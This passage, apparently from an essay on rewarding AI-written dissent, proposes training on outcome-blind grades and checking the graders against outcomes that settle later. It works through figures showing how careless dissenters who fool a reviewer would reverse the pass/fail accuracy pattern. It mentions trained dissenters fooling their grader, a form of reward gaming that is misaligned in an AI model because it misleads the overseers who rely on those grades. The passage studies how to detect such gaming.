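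Dissent has the opposite shortage, since a reviewer can grade a memo the day it is written but may wait years for the outcome. It would make more sense to base the reward on outcome-blind grades and use whatever outcomes arrive to check the graders. In the archive, 25% of the dissents that the alert reviewer passed proved right, compared with 12% of those she failed. Once the careless dissenters had fooled her, the figures would be 15% and 20%. The dissents she passed would then be right less often than those she failed, and the developer would know to stop training on her grades. Nobody seems to have tried this on dissent.

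The check would need many settled cases. With only 100, a developer could expect eight of 32 passes and eight of 68 failures to be right, and a few lucky dissents could hide the difference. Several hundred would give a clearer answer if they resembled the cases that never get settled, but they probably wouldn't, because the dissents nobody can check include the ones that persuaded a panel to cancel.
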